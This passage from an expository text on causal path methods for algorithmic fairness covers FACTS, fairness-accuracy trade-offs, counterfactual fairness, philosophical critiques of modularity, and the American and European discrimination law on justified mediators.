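Even with the right causal order, the credit given to one feature can combine the effects of several paths. Model 4 uses department and an interview score, and the interview score accounts for 0.16 of the 0.34 gap. Interviewers' responses to sex contribute 0.10 of that, and their responses to department contribute 0.06. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of racial differences in COVID-19 outcomes. These partly reflect access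 to care, which depends on both economic status and food insecurity, and the two problems require different policies.

Their method, FACTS, starts by finding every active path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction. A path is active if no two arrows on it meet head to head. In the graph

$$A \leftarrow X_1 \rightarrow \hat{Y}, \qquad A \rightarrow X_3 \rightarrow \hat{Y}, \qquad A \rightarrow X_3 \leftarrow X_4 \rightarrow \hat{Y},$$

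where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, the first two paths are active. The third isn't, because $X_3$ is a common effect of $A$ and $X_4$. The program extends paths from $A$ one feature at a time and drops any path that stops being active.

$X_1$ is a cause of $A$, so the path through $X_1$ carries correlation but no influence of $A$. Pan and colleagues include such paths because they want to account for the whole gap. Path-specific effects follow only the arrows leading away from $A$, so they leave out the part of the gap that comes from these paths.

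The program then runs a Shapley calculation with the paths as players. For each feature on a path, it fits an equation that predicts the feature from those before it, and keeps the person's residual. To evaluate a set of paths, it sends the person's actual value of $A$ along those paths and a randomly drawn value along all the others, and averages the predictions over the random draws. A path's contribution is the change in this average when the path is added to the set, averaged over all orders of adding the paths. The path's share of the gap is the difference between its average contributions in the two groups. For model 4, which is linear, the shares equal the path-specific effects.

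For a path like $A \leftarrow X_1 \rightarrow \hat{Y}$, the fitted equation predicts a cause from its effect. The result is a statistical share of the gap, which an auditor should not read as an influence of the sensitive attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues define unresolved discrimination only in terms of directed paths.

Pan and colleagues first tested FACTS on artificial data where they knew the true contributions. For neural networks, the relative error was 0.06 on linear data and 0.10 on nonlinear data, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for path-specific effects. On real data they checked how much of the gap the paths left unexplained:

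| Data | Path-specific effects | FACTS |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 23–29% | 7–10% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 59–66% | 6–15% |

Both methods covered the same paths in this comparison, so omitted paths cannot explain the difference. Interactions between paths are a more likely reason, since path-specific effects don't have to add up to the total effect.

In the income data, the path from sex through marital status accounted for 0.116 of the gap and the path through working hours for 0.024. In a health survey of 14,704 people, the model predicted survival over 15 years. The largest path from race ran through economic status and contributed 0.0324. Another 0.0031 ran from economic status through the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Distal attribution had combined the two amounts into 0.0355 for economic status.

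In the COMPAS data on 6,172 criminal defendants, the path from race to age to the prediction received the largest credit (0.109), followed by the path from race to prior crimes (0.066). But race does not determine anyone's age. The two are probably correlated because of who was arrested and entered the data, so the largest credit in this explanation does not reflect an influence of race.

Pan and colleagues also used the results to build fairer models by switching off paths that added much to the gap but little to accuracy. For the survival model, a moderate setting kept the path through economic status and a path through blood-cell counts, whose share of −0.0082 offset part of the first. The researchers admit that keeping two opposing paths may seem odd, and see this as a limit of measuring fairness with a single number.

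### The accuracy lost by removing a path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy is lost by removing a path. They divide the gap into a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators and a spurious effect from common causes. For every set $S$ of these effects, they look for the most accurate predictor $\hat{Y}^S$ in which the effects in $S$ are zero and the others are the same size as in the recorded outcomes. Requiring the other effects to match guards against induced discrimination. This requirement would rule out model 3, whose indirect effect is 0.276, compared with 0.24 in the records.

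The path-specific excess loss is the extra error from enlarging the set from $S$ to $S'$:

$$E\big[L(\hat{Y}^{S'}, Y)\big] - E\big[L(\hat{Y}^{S}, Y)\big],$$

where $L$ measures the error of a prediction. The cost of removing one effect depends on which effects are already gone. With three effects there are six orders, and averaging over them gives a Shapley value.

Suppose the university admits applicants at model 2's rates and considers only predictors that add a term for sex to a term for department. There is no spurious effect, so two orders are enough. The errors are squared:

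| Effect removed | Cost if removed first | Cost if removed second | Average cost | Reduction in gap | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0025 | 0.0145 | 0.0085 | 0.10 | 11.8 |
| Indirect | 0.0400 | 0.0520 | 0.0460 | 0.24 | 5.2 |

Removing the bonus for men is the cheaper way to narrow the gap. It costs almost six times as much if department has already gone, because sex then partly stands in for department. (The paper's own linear example makes this overlap too small. If $\alpha$ is the direct effect, $\beta$ the effect on the mediator and $\gamma$ the mediator's effect on the outcome, the overlap is $\alpha\beta\gamma$. The paper has half of that, because the calculation treats the sensitive attribute and the mediator as unrelated.)

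Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three datasets, using neural networks as predictors:

- For the salaries of American government employees in 2018, removing the indirect effect of sex cost the most accuracy. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap most for its cost.
- For COMPAS, they measured accuracy by how often the model ranks someone who reoffended above someone who did not. Removing the indirect effect of race cost about 12 percent and narrowed the gap by 5 percent. For the spurious effect the figures were 6 and 3 percent, and the direct effect was negligible.
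- For defaults on credit cards, only the indirect effect of sex mattered. Removing it cost about 5 percent of accuracy and narrowed the gap by 1.5 percent.

In the COMPAS analysis, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age as a common cause, so they count its correlation with race as part of the spurious effect. Pan and colleagues list the same correlation as a path from race.

They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, as expected, because the best predictor under a constraint cannot beat the best predictor without one. The size of the accuracy loss is the useful result, but they measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes. In the admissions example, the 0.0025 loss for the direct effect comes only from no longer reproducing the committee's bonus for men, so a university that considers the bonus unfair has no reason to regret it.

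### An automated fairness report

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* presents FairMind, a system released in April 2026 that is meant to make such analyses available to people without training in causal statistics. The user names the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the mediators and the common causes. Ordinary software then estimates the effects, and a language model turns the numbers into a written report.

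The language model does none of the calculations, for good reason. When the researchers gave a model the raw records of 395 students, it got both the total effect and the mediator's role wrong, and used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text that such models process). But this was only one comparison, and it doesn't show whether readers understand the reports.

To divide an indirect effect among several mediators, the system switches them one at a time from the values typical of one group to those typical of the other. Each mediator gets credit for the change its switch causes. These changes add up to the indirect effect, but the order of the switches can affect how much credit each mediator gets, as it does for features.

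Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for applicants who choose department 1 and have taken an advanced mathematics course, and 0.2 for everyone else. Among men, 80 percent choose the department and 80 percent take the course. Among women, both figures are 20 percent. Within each sex the two choices are independent, so 64 percent of men and 4 percent of women do both. The indirect effect of being a man is therefore 0.4 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 0.24.

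| Order | Department | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Department first | 0.048 | 0.192 |
| Course first | 0.192 | 0.048 |

The two mediators play identical roles, and neither influences the other, so the causal graph gives no reason to prefer either order. The researchers prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are unrelated among people with the same sex and common causes. The proof works for any model that adds up a separate term for each mediator, because switching one mediator doesn't change the other terms.

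A different problem arises when one mediator influences another. For model 4, the paper's definition would credit department with 0.18, the effect of changing department while the interview score stays the same. The paper's formula for estimating this effect gives 0.24 because it lets the interview score respond to the change. Like other path-specific effects, the 0.18 cannot be calculated from records alone.

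The conclusion also depends on how the user classifies the variables. In one analysis of the census income data, the system attributed most of the gap between men and women to a direct effect. In another, the user included relationship (the person's position in the household) among the common causes. The total effect of sex then fell to 0.5 percentage points, the spurious effect rose to 16.8, and the researchers saw no substantial discrimination.

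That conclusion is unreliable. The categories of relationship include "husband" and "wife", which depend partly on sex, so relationship cannot be a common cause of sex and income. Adjusting for it also means comparing husbands with women recorded as husbands, and the data contain almost no such records. The reported gap fell from about 19 points to 17.4 between the two analyses, although the observed gap does not depend on the graph. The software adds an artificial record to every combination of values, which probably distorted the estimates where real records were scarce.

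### What a wrong arrow does

These methods ask for different amounts of causal knowledge:

| Method | What the analyst has to supply |
|---|---|
| Gap by feature, marginal averages | No causal graph |
| Shapley Flow | The complete graph, and an equation for each feature with recorded causes |
| FACTS | The graph, in which some arrows can lack a direction, and an equation for each feature on a path |
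| Path-specific excess loss | A list of mediators and a list of common causes, with no hidden causes linking the groups of variables |
| Automated report | The same two lists, plus an order within each list to separate its members |

If an arrow's direction is unknown and would affect the order of the paths, FACTS merges the features that the arrow connects. The analyst then learns less about each feature but does not have to guess the direction. The excess-loss method requires little knowledge of the graph, but it needs eight separate predictors for three effects, and the number doubles with each additional path.

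A mistake in the graph may not show up in the results. If an analyst using Shapley Flow reverses the arrow between sex and department, the credit leaving sex under model 2 falls from 0.17 to 0.05, but the credits at every boundary still add up to 0.25. With FACTS, an analyst could detect a missing arrow, because the paths would leave 0.24 of the gap unexplained, but not a reversed one, because the path through department would keep its 0.24 and only change from causal to non-causal. An arrow that represents no real influence does less harm in Shapley Flow, where its edge would get no credit and the other credits would stay the same. In the exclusive-or example, such an arrow completely changed the distal shares.

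Wang and colleagues defend requiring a complete graph by pointing out that simpler methods also make causal assumptions, without stating them. This is a fair reply, but a complete graph doesn't determine the credits by itself, because they also depend on how each cause works.

Suppose every applicant draws a random number between 0 and 1. Men choose department 1 if their number is below 0.8, and women choose it if theirs is below 0.2. Wang and colleagues model categories this way. The edge from sex to department then gets 0.135 for the man in department 1, instead of the 0.12 from the linear equation. If women instead choose department 1 when their number is above 0.8, the graph and the records stay the same, but the edge gets 0.16, because no woman with his number would have chosen department 1.

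## Which causal paths count as unfair

Under model 1, men's average prediction is 0.24 higher than women's, and the whole gap passes through department choice. Attributions and effect estimates cannot show whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through department choice.

Researchers have proposed four general rules for deciding which paths from the sensitive attribute are unfair. The first counts every path as unfair, the second counts every path that lacks a justification, and the third counts only paths that run through a proxy. The fourth requires someone to judge each path separately. All four rules concern only directed paths.

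*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) shows why correlations are not enough, using an employer who considers applicants' criminal convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of the people with one and 12.5 percent of those without, so a conviction hurts an applicant's chances. The actual hiring rates hide this effect because men are far more likely than women to have a conviction and the employer prefers men. The employer hires 5.95 percent of the people with a conviction and 5.15 percent of those without.

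### Four rules for one path

The strictest rule comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group. Write $\hat{Y}_m$ for the prediction an applicant would get if someone set the applicant's sex to $m$. For an applicant with features $x$ and sex $m$, and for the other sex $m'$, the rule is

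$$P(\hat{Y}_{m} = y \mid x, m) = P(\hat{Y}_{m'} = y \mid x, m) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Model 1 fails, because the same applicant might have chosen another department as a member of the other sex.

The best argument for this rule is that other people's discrimination can affect a person's record before any model uses it. If employers refuse to hire members of some group, those people will default on loans more often, and a lender that predicts default perfectly will still pass the employers' prejudice on to its customers. Leaving out the sensitive attribute does not solve the problem. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them. In a linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race, which separates the two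 reasons for buying a red car.

Race and sex influence most of the features a model could use, so Kusner and colleagues estimate the part of each feature that these attributes do not explain. They tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier grades. The typical error was 0.873 with all features, including race and sex, and 0.918 with only the unexplained parts. The comparison lacks a model that predicts the same grade for everyone, so it is hard to tell from this apparently small increase how much useful information was left.

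In the admissions example, the unexplained part of department choice is the residual $D - 0.2 - 0.6M$. A model that uses only this residual, with model 1's weight of 0.4 and its average of 0.40, is

$$f = 0.4 + 0.4\,(D - 0.2 - 0.6M) = 0.32 + 0.4\,D - 0.24\,M.$$

This model differs from the earlier one only in its constant. Its penalty for men offsets their preference for department 1, so men and women have equal average predictions. But within each department, a woman's prediction is 24 points higher than a man's, and the man in department 1 has a proximate share of −0.048. Anyone who considers department choice legitimate would say that this model discriminates against men. A model can therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness and fail the other rules, so counterfactual fairness is not simply a stricter version of them.

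Another objection is that the causal graph adds nothing. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Two simple benchmarks also outperformed three published methods for counterfactual fairness on several data sets. But the equivalence can't hold in general. In the COMPAS data, a model that used only age would be counterfactually fair, because race does not influence age, even though its average predictions would differ by race. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also notes that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fairness between groups. Rosenblatt's argument is stronger when the sensitive attribute is unrelated to every variable it does not influence, as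 in the admissions example.

Kusner and colleagues relax their rule for the Berkeley case. In a supplement to their paper, they accept the higher rejection rate among women if the choice of course was under the applicants' control, since "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" produced the difference. For such cases, they offer a path-dependent version of the rule, in which an accepted mediator keeps its actual value when the analyst changes the applicant's sex.

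Kilbertus and colleagues start from the same suspicion but allow a resolving variable to remove it. This skeptic view is useful when the analyst knows little, because a path that nobody has thought about counts as suspect, and whoever wants to use it has to defend it. But the view can never accept the direct path, which some people would want to keep. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, mention an admissions committee that considers race directly as affirmative action but wants to block the influence of race through culturally biased tests.

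The benevolent view, also from Kilbertus and colleagues, reverses the default and allows every path except those through a proxy, such as a name, a visual feature or the language a person speaks at home. A variable exhibits *potential* proxy discrimination if it is not itself a proxy and a directed path from the sensitive attribute reaches it through one. A prediction exhibits proxy discrimination, without the "potential", if changing the proxy $P$ would change the distribution of predictions. To avoid it, a model must satisfy

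$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(P = p)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(P = p')) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } p'.$$

Suppose interviewers give applicants with typically male names an extra 0.5 points, and a model adds 0.2 to its prediction for each interview point. Even if the name is removed from the model's inputs, a male name still raises the prediction by 0.1 through the interview score. The developer can cancel this effect by including the name as an input and subtracting 0.1 for male names. Any other effect of sex on the interview score remains, as the benevolent view intends.

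One practical advantage of this view is that it leaves the model more features to work with. Another is that an auditor can change the name on an application, whereas it is hard to say what changing a person's sex would involve. But the view counts everything as fair unless someone has labelled it a proxy. Taken literally, it even counts the bonus in model 2 as fair, because the direct path from sex to the prediction contains no proxy. To count the bonus as unfair, the analyst has to treat the "sex" entry on the form as a proxy for the applicant's sex. The rule can also be too strict. If department is a proxy, it may not affect any model's predictions, even for people whose choice of department had nothing to do with their sex.

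The last position is that no default works for every case. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be a reasonable way to choose construction workers but not accountants, so the path from gender through the test to the hiring decision can be fair for one job and unfair for another. Employment lawyers discuss such requirements as matters of business necessity. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes a graph with the same structure as model 4, which uses department and an interview score. It allows the paths through one mediator, including the one that continues to the other mediator, and forbids the path that goes directly from the protected attribute to the other mediator. In model 4, this would mean accepting the 0.24 that passes through department and rejecting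 the 0.10 that comes from interviewers' responses to sex.

Bhadane and colleagues observe that the Berkeley admissions case is often used to motivate path-specific rules, on the assumption that only the direct effect of sex is unfair. Chiappa made this assumption in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), after altering the records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants to add direct discrimination against women. A method that disregarded the direct path and kept the path through department predicted decisions with 67.1 percent accuracy, close to the 67.9 percent that Chiappa was aiming for. The experiment shows that the method can apply a judgment about which paths are unfair, but Chiappa had to assume that judgment.

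Kilbertus and colleagues say that judging every path is "tedious in practice" and think that resolving variables and proxies cover most cases. A more serious problem is that removing an unfair path can alter the fair ones. In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear model under the constraint that the effects along the unfair paths sum to zero. Many combinations of coefficients satisfy this constraint, and the fitted combination changed even the influence of a variable unrelated to the sensitive attribute. People who had accepted that variable's original influence might not accept the new one.

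The two models from the admissions example show how far the rules diverge:

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every path is unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Unfair unless resolved; department accepted | Fair | Unfair |
| Unfair unless resolved; department not accepted | Unfair | Unfair |
| Fair unless through a proxy; department not a proxy | Fair | Fair, unless the "sex" entry is a proxy |
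| Fair unless through a proxy; department a proxy | Unfair | Unfair |
| Path by path | Depends on the path through department | Depends on both paths |

The attributions are the same in every row. With a single mediator, the skeptic and benevolent views lead to the same conclusion about model 1 once someone has classified department choice, so the views differ on variables that nobody has classified.

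### When department choice stops being a justification

Treating the path through department choice as fair assumes that applicants chose freely. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* questions this assumption because some departments may have been unwelcoming to women or may have advertised in a way that discouraged them from applying. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) considers a university where such cultural pressure explains the differences between departments, and counts both the direct path and the path through department as unfair. Including both paths raises the unfair effect under model 2 from 0.10 to 0.34.

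The same judgment affects what an individual applicant could claim. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) gives a way to correct a single prediction when the causes are linear. A woman in department 2 has a prediction of 0.20 under model 2. Correcting only the direct path gives her the bonus and raises the prediction to 0.30. If the path through department is also unfair, the correction also adds 0.4 times the 0.6 by which being a man shifts department choice, so her prediction becomes 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.54.

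In practice, some women will have been steered away and others will have had no interest in department 1. Suppose that without any discouragement, half of the women would have applied there instead of 20 percent. Discouragement then accounts for 0.12 of the 0.24 that passes through department. A list of resolving variables cannot accept only the other half. Recording the discouragement as a separate mediator, such as advice from teachers, gives two paths:

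$$\text{sex} \rightarrow \text{advice} \rightarrow \text{department} \rightarrow \text{prediction}, \qquad \text{sex} \rightarrow \text{department} \rightarrow \text{prediction}.$$

Even then, accepting department as a resolving variable would excuse both paths, since it lies on both. Either labelling the advice a proxy or judging each path on its own would distinguish them. If records of the advice exist, this is a good reason to prefer one of those two rules.

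Better records would not settle whether the path through department choice is fair. Bickel and colleagues attributed women's choices to their earlier socialization and education, which the university did not control. The path can therefore count as fair if the question is what the university did wrong, but not if it is whether women lost places through no fault of their own, regardless of who steered them.

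The university could also discriminate by cutting places in a department that women freely choose. Suppose department 2 used to admit 40 percent of its applicants, and the university reduced this to 20 percent because so many applicants were women. The cut accounts for half of the 24-point gap in model 1. The arrow from department to admission now reflects the university's prejudice, even though the arrow from sex to department is fair. Under the skeptic view, model 1 would still count as nondiscriminatory if department remained a resolving variable.

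An auditor cannot detect this from a causal graph of individual applicants, either. No single applicant's sex affects the number of places, so changing it in the graph doesn't change that number. The relevant variable is the share of women among all applicants. An auditor would have to study departments instead of applicants, for example by checking whether places fell as the share of women rose.

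Tang and colleagues allow an analyst to object to any arrow in the graph, even one that does not start at the sensitive attribute. They would train the model without a fairness constraint, then replace the value passed along the objectionable arrow with a reference value chosen to benefit the least advantaged. For model 1, this would mean treating everyone as an applicant to department 1 and predicting 0.60. This avoids distorting the other arrows. But it also removes any part of the difference between departments that is unrelated to prejudice, and the university could not admit 60 percent of its applicants without adding places.

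### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to using such rules to design decisions at all. Their example is a university with a limited number of places that knows each applicant's race and test score $x$. The value of admitting an applicant is

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda\,G,$$

where $G$ is 1 for members of an underrepresented group and 0 for others, and $\lambda \ge 0$ measures how much a stakeholder cares about diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy that needs no more places is better for every stakeholder, whatever their $\lambda$.

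In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which in turn affected academic preparation and test scores. For each of several causal definitions of fairness, the best policy that satisfied the definition produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another policy would have. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. The best policy was also a lottery under a rule that forbade only the path from race through educational opportunities directly to test scores.

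A version of the admissions example shows where the lottery comes from. Suppose again that a random number between 0 and 1 determines each applicant's choice, with men choosing department 1 below 0.8 and women below 0.2. The university knows only sex and department, and its policy must give each kind of applicant the same average chance as the other sex:

- A woman in department 1 would also have chosen it as a man, so men and women in department 1 must have the same chance.
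- A man in department 2 would also have chosen it as a woman, so men and women in department 2 must have the same chance.
- A man in department 1 would, as a woman, have chosen department 1 with probability 1/4 and department 2 with probability 3/4. His chance must equal the average of women's chances in the two departments, weighted in this way. Since it already equals the chance of women in department 1, it must also equal the chance of women in department 2.

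All four kinds of applicants therefore have the same chance.

The general theorem about lotteries assumes that the rule holds for every combination of recorded features, and that changing someone's race can lead to any value of the features that race influences. If the records also contained age, and race did not influence it, the university could admit people by age but still not by test score.

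Nilforoshan and colleagues point out an exception. If race lowered everyone's score by the same number of points, the university could use two cutoffs that differed by that number. The residual model, $0.32 + 0.4D - 0.24M$, relies on the same exception by assuming that being a man shifts everyone's department choice by 0.6, which is impossible when there are only two departments. If the random numbers determine the choice, the model equalizes the averages for men and women but is not counterfactually fair to each applicant.

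The theorem about dominated policies holds for "almost every" population, meaning that exceptions require a numerical coincidence. It assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. It also assumes that the value of admitting someone varies continuously, so large numbers of applicants do not tie.

One reply is that these stakeholders care only about who gets in. The formula for $u(x)$ leaves out the preference of someone who, whatever the final mix of students, objects to losing points for a disadvantage that discrimination caused. This is fair, but it may not persuade an applicant from the underrepresented group whom the alternative policy would have admitted.

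A more technical reply is that the theorem does not cover path-specific rules that constrain only the average effect over everyone, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. It requires a path-specific rule to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicants. Suppose a university applies an average rule to all paths from race, and race has no common cause with the other features. The rule then amounts to equal admission rates, and the university can satisfy it by admitting the strongest applicants from each group. If the underrepresented group would otherwise have had a lower rate, no other policy offers both more graduates and more diversity. Kusner and colleagues reject average rules, however, because such rules can hide discrimination in both directions.

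The theorems are also compatible with measuring the influence of race or sex. An auditor can report that model 2 favours men by 10 points within departments without requiring the university to make any particular effect zero. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences and counting any preference for diversity as part of the value of admitting someone. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate those consequences and to find out what people prefer. The dispute about department choice would remain under their approach, because someone who believes women were steered away would presumably want to give more weight to admitting them.

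### Whether sex can be separated from its mediators

All of these rules assume that an analyst can consider changing an applicant's sex while the department stays the same. This assumption is called modularity, and it means that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be altered without altering the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, think the assumption rests on a mistake about what sex is. Without modularity, the direct effect of 0.10 in model 2 would have no clear meaning.

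Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion, where the problem is easier to see. Their example is a graph with arrows from being Catholic to attending Mass on Sunday and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the graph is modular, all Catholics could start attending Jewish services on Saturday instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. They find this absurd because such practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, and they call these features constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, whereas constitutive features make up a thing at a given moment, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a molecule of water.

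They argue that sex as a social category works the same way. Part of what it means to be a woman in a society may be that other people regard her as suited to the humanities and not to mathematics. On this view, department choice is part of the pattern that makes sex socially important, rather than an effect of sex as something separate.

In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's best argument, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but they argue that it would lack the special wrongness of rejecting women, because sex affects people's prospects in many other parts of life and earlobes do not. Those influences include the indirect effects that an analyst sets aside to isolate the direct effect of sex, so the analyst would be ignoring facts that make the direct effect discriminatory.

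If they are right, the proximate share of zero under model 1 does not show that the model ignores sex, since the model uses something that partly makes up sex. They do not conclude that every such use is wrong. Deciding which uses are wrong would take a moral theory and diagrams of what constitutes a category. But they do not explain how to use such a diagram to judge a particular model, so an auditor who abandoned causal graphs because of their argument would have little to replace them with.

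*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a related difficulty for counterfactual fairness. Before asking what would have happened to a woman had she been a man, someone has to choose which imaginary worlds to consider and which of them are closest to the real one. They have to decide, for example, whether the man went to the same school and whether his teachers encouraged him in mathematics. Different answers could lead to different departments and so to different predictions.

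Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a set of more specific changes. Each change may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. This gives the intervention a meaning, but the analyst still has to decide which changes to include. If the set includes changes to the expectations that lead people to different departments, little may be left to call a direct effect.

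### Changing a name or an entry in a form

A more promising reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives about the person. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest this for race, for example by changing the name on a job application or masking a person's appearance. Nabi and Shpitser cite experiments in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under typically white or typically Black names. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that reports of discrimination often concern perceived membership in a group. In an Indian study, for example, teachers gave lower marks to exams that appeared to come from lower-caste children.

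To audit a model, the auditor only has to switch the "sex" entry, which under model 2 changes any prediction by 0.10, whatever the right account of sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that features that usually go together can occur separately in an individual, since some Catholics reject the Pope. An audit of individual predictions seems to need no more than that, because one more woman applying to department 1 would not change what it means to be a woman or what people think of the department. Their objection has more force against predicting the results of a reform, such as one after which women applied to department 1 as often as men, because a change on that scale could alter how committees see both women and the department.

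But the reply covers only part of the dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of name experiments repeat the same mistake. A name may suggest a person's class or neighbourhood as well as race, and an employer's reaction depends on everything the employer associates with it. The experiment can show that the reaction exists, but not which associations produced it or why it is wrong. Changing a name also cannot show which department a woman would have chosen as a man. The 0.10 in model 2 is therefore well supported as a fact about the model, but the 0.24 through department still depends on a counterfactual that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

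*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) offers a philosophical account of discrimination that does not use causal paths. Hinsch argues that lists of protected attributes cannot explain what is wrong with discrimination, because they name groups that have suffered from it and so already presuppose an account of the wrong. Hinsch also sees discrimination as a social pattern, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do in the earlobe example. A single employer who rejects women treats them unfairly, but they can find work elsewhere. The specific wrong of discrimination arises when many employers do the same.

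Under Hinsch's test, a procedure is fair if it has equal predictive values, meaning that positive predictions are equally accurate across groups, and so are negative predictions. Any remaining inequality is a matter of distributive justice. Its fairness depends on whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether society as a whole distributes benefits and burdens justly.

Suppose the university predicts admission for everyone whose chance under model 1 is above one half, and the committee admits people at model 1's rates. For both sexes, 60 percent of the predicted admissions and 80 percent of the predicted refusals are correct. The procedure passes, although it predicts admission for 80 percent of men and only 20 percent of women. Hinsch can therefore call the procedure fair and still ask whether the result is just. Separating these two questions seems to describe the Berkeley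 dispute better than a single verdict does.

However, the test is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. If the committee gave men the bonus from model 2, the same predictions of admission would be right for 70 percent of men and 60 percent of women, and a model that ignored sex would fail the test because of the committee's prejudice. The university could try to predict graduation instead of its own past decisions, but graduation may also depend on how departments treat women after admitting them.

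## What discrimination law accepts as a justified path

Courts were deciding disputes about mediators long before feature attribution methods existed. An employer that requires a diploma or a bank that considers neighbourhoods relies on a variable that race influences, and a judge may have to decide whether the law allows this.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The corresponding terms in the European Union and the United Kingdom are direct and indirect discrimination. Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment in employment, a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by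 appropriate and necessary means. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

The leading American case on neutral criteria is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Employees hired before the requirement did the same work well without a diploma, and the company had not studied whether schooling affected performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In causal terms, race influenced schooling, schooling influenced hiring, and the company could not show that schooling mattered for the work.

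An employer that uses sex itself has far fewer defences. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), women had to pay 14.84 percent more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court found disparate treatment, since many women would not live longer than the men they worked with.

The EU's Court of Justice ended sex-based insurance pricing in *Test-Achats* (2011), effective December 2012. The European Commission then issued guidelines that allowed insurers to keep using factors correlated with sex if those factors were true risk factors in their own right. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if men drive more powerful cars, but it may not use the driver's height or weight as a proxy for sex.

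### The order of proof

An American disparate-impact claim about employment has three stages, which Congress wrote into law in 1991:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative practice would meet the employer's need with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

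Suppose the same rules applied to the university in the admissions example, and it admitted people at model 1's rates. It would admit 28 percent of women and 52 percent of men. The women's rate would be 54 percent of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that American agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for identifying a disparity. The university would have to explain why applicants to department 1 should have a better chance of admission. If it answered that department 1 has more places, a claimant could propose moving places until both departments admitted 40 percent of their applicants. That would close the gap without changing the total number admitted. Whether it would serve the university equally well depends on facts outside a causal graph of applicants, such as the cost of teaching each subject.

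European courts follow a similar order, but the defendant has more to prove. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to show that its criterion is necessary, including that no less harmful criterion would do. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85 percent more than women on average, and employees could not tell how the company had applied its criteria for pay supplements. The Court of Justice held that an employer with such an opaque pay system has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

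Finding an alternative can be technically difficult. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan imagines a bank that predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, both signs of divorce. If applicants' history of military service predicts defaults equally well and is unrelated to marital status, the bank doesn't need the other two variables. Fagan would require lenders to drop a proxy whenever they can do so without losing accuracy, and would leave the search for alternatives to claimants, provided they can get the data.

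To identify the proxies, Fagan adds marital status to the model and finds that the other two variables lose all their predictive power. The example doesn't quite work, because those two variables together predict default perfectly, and so does marital status. Nothing in the records favors crediting the pair over marital status, or the reverse. Whichever is considered first gets all the credit, as in the choice between distal and proximate attribution.

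### Where causal effects and legal categories differ

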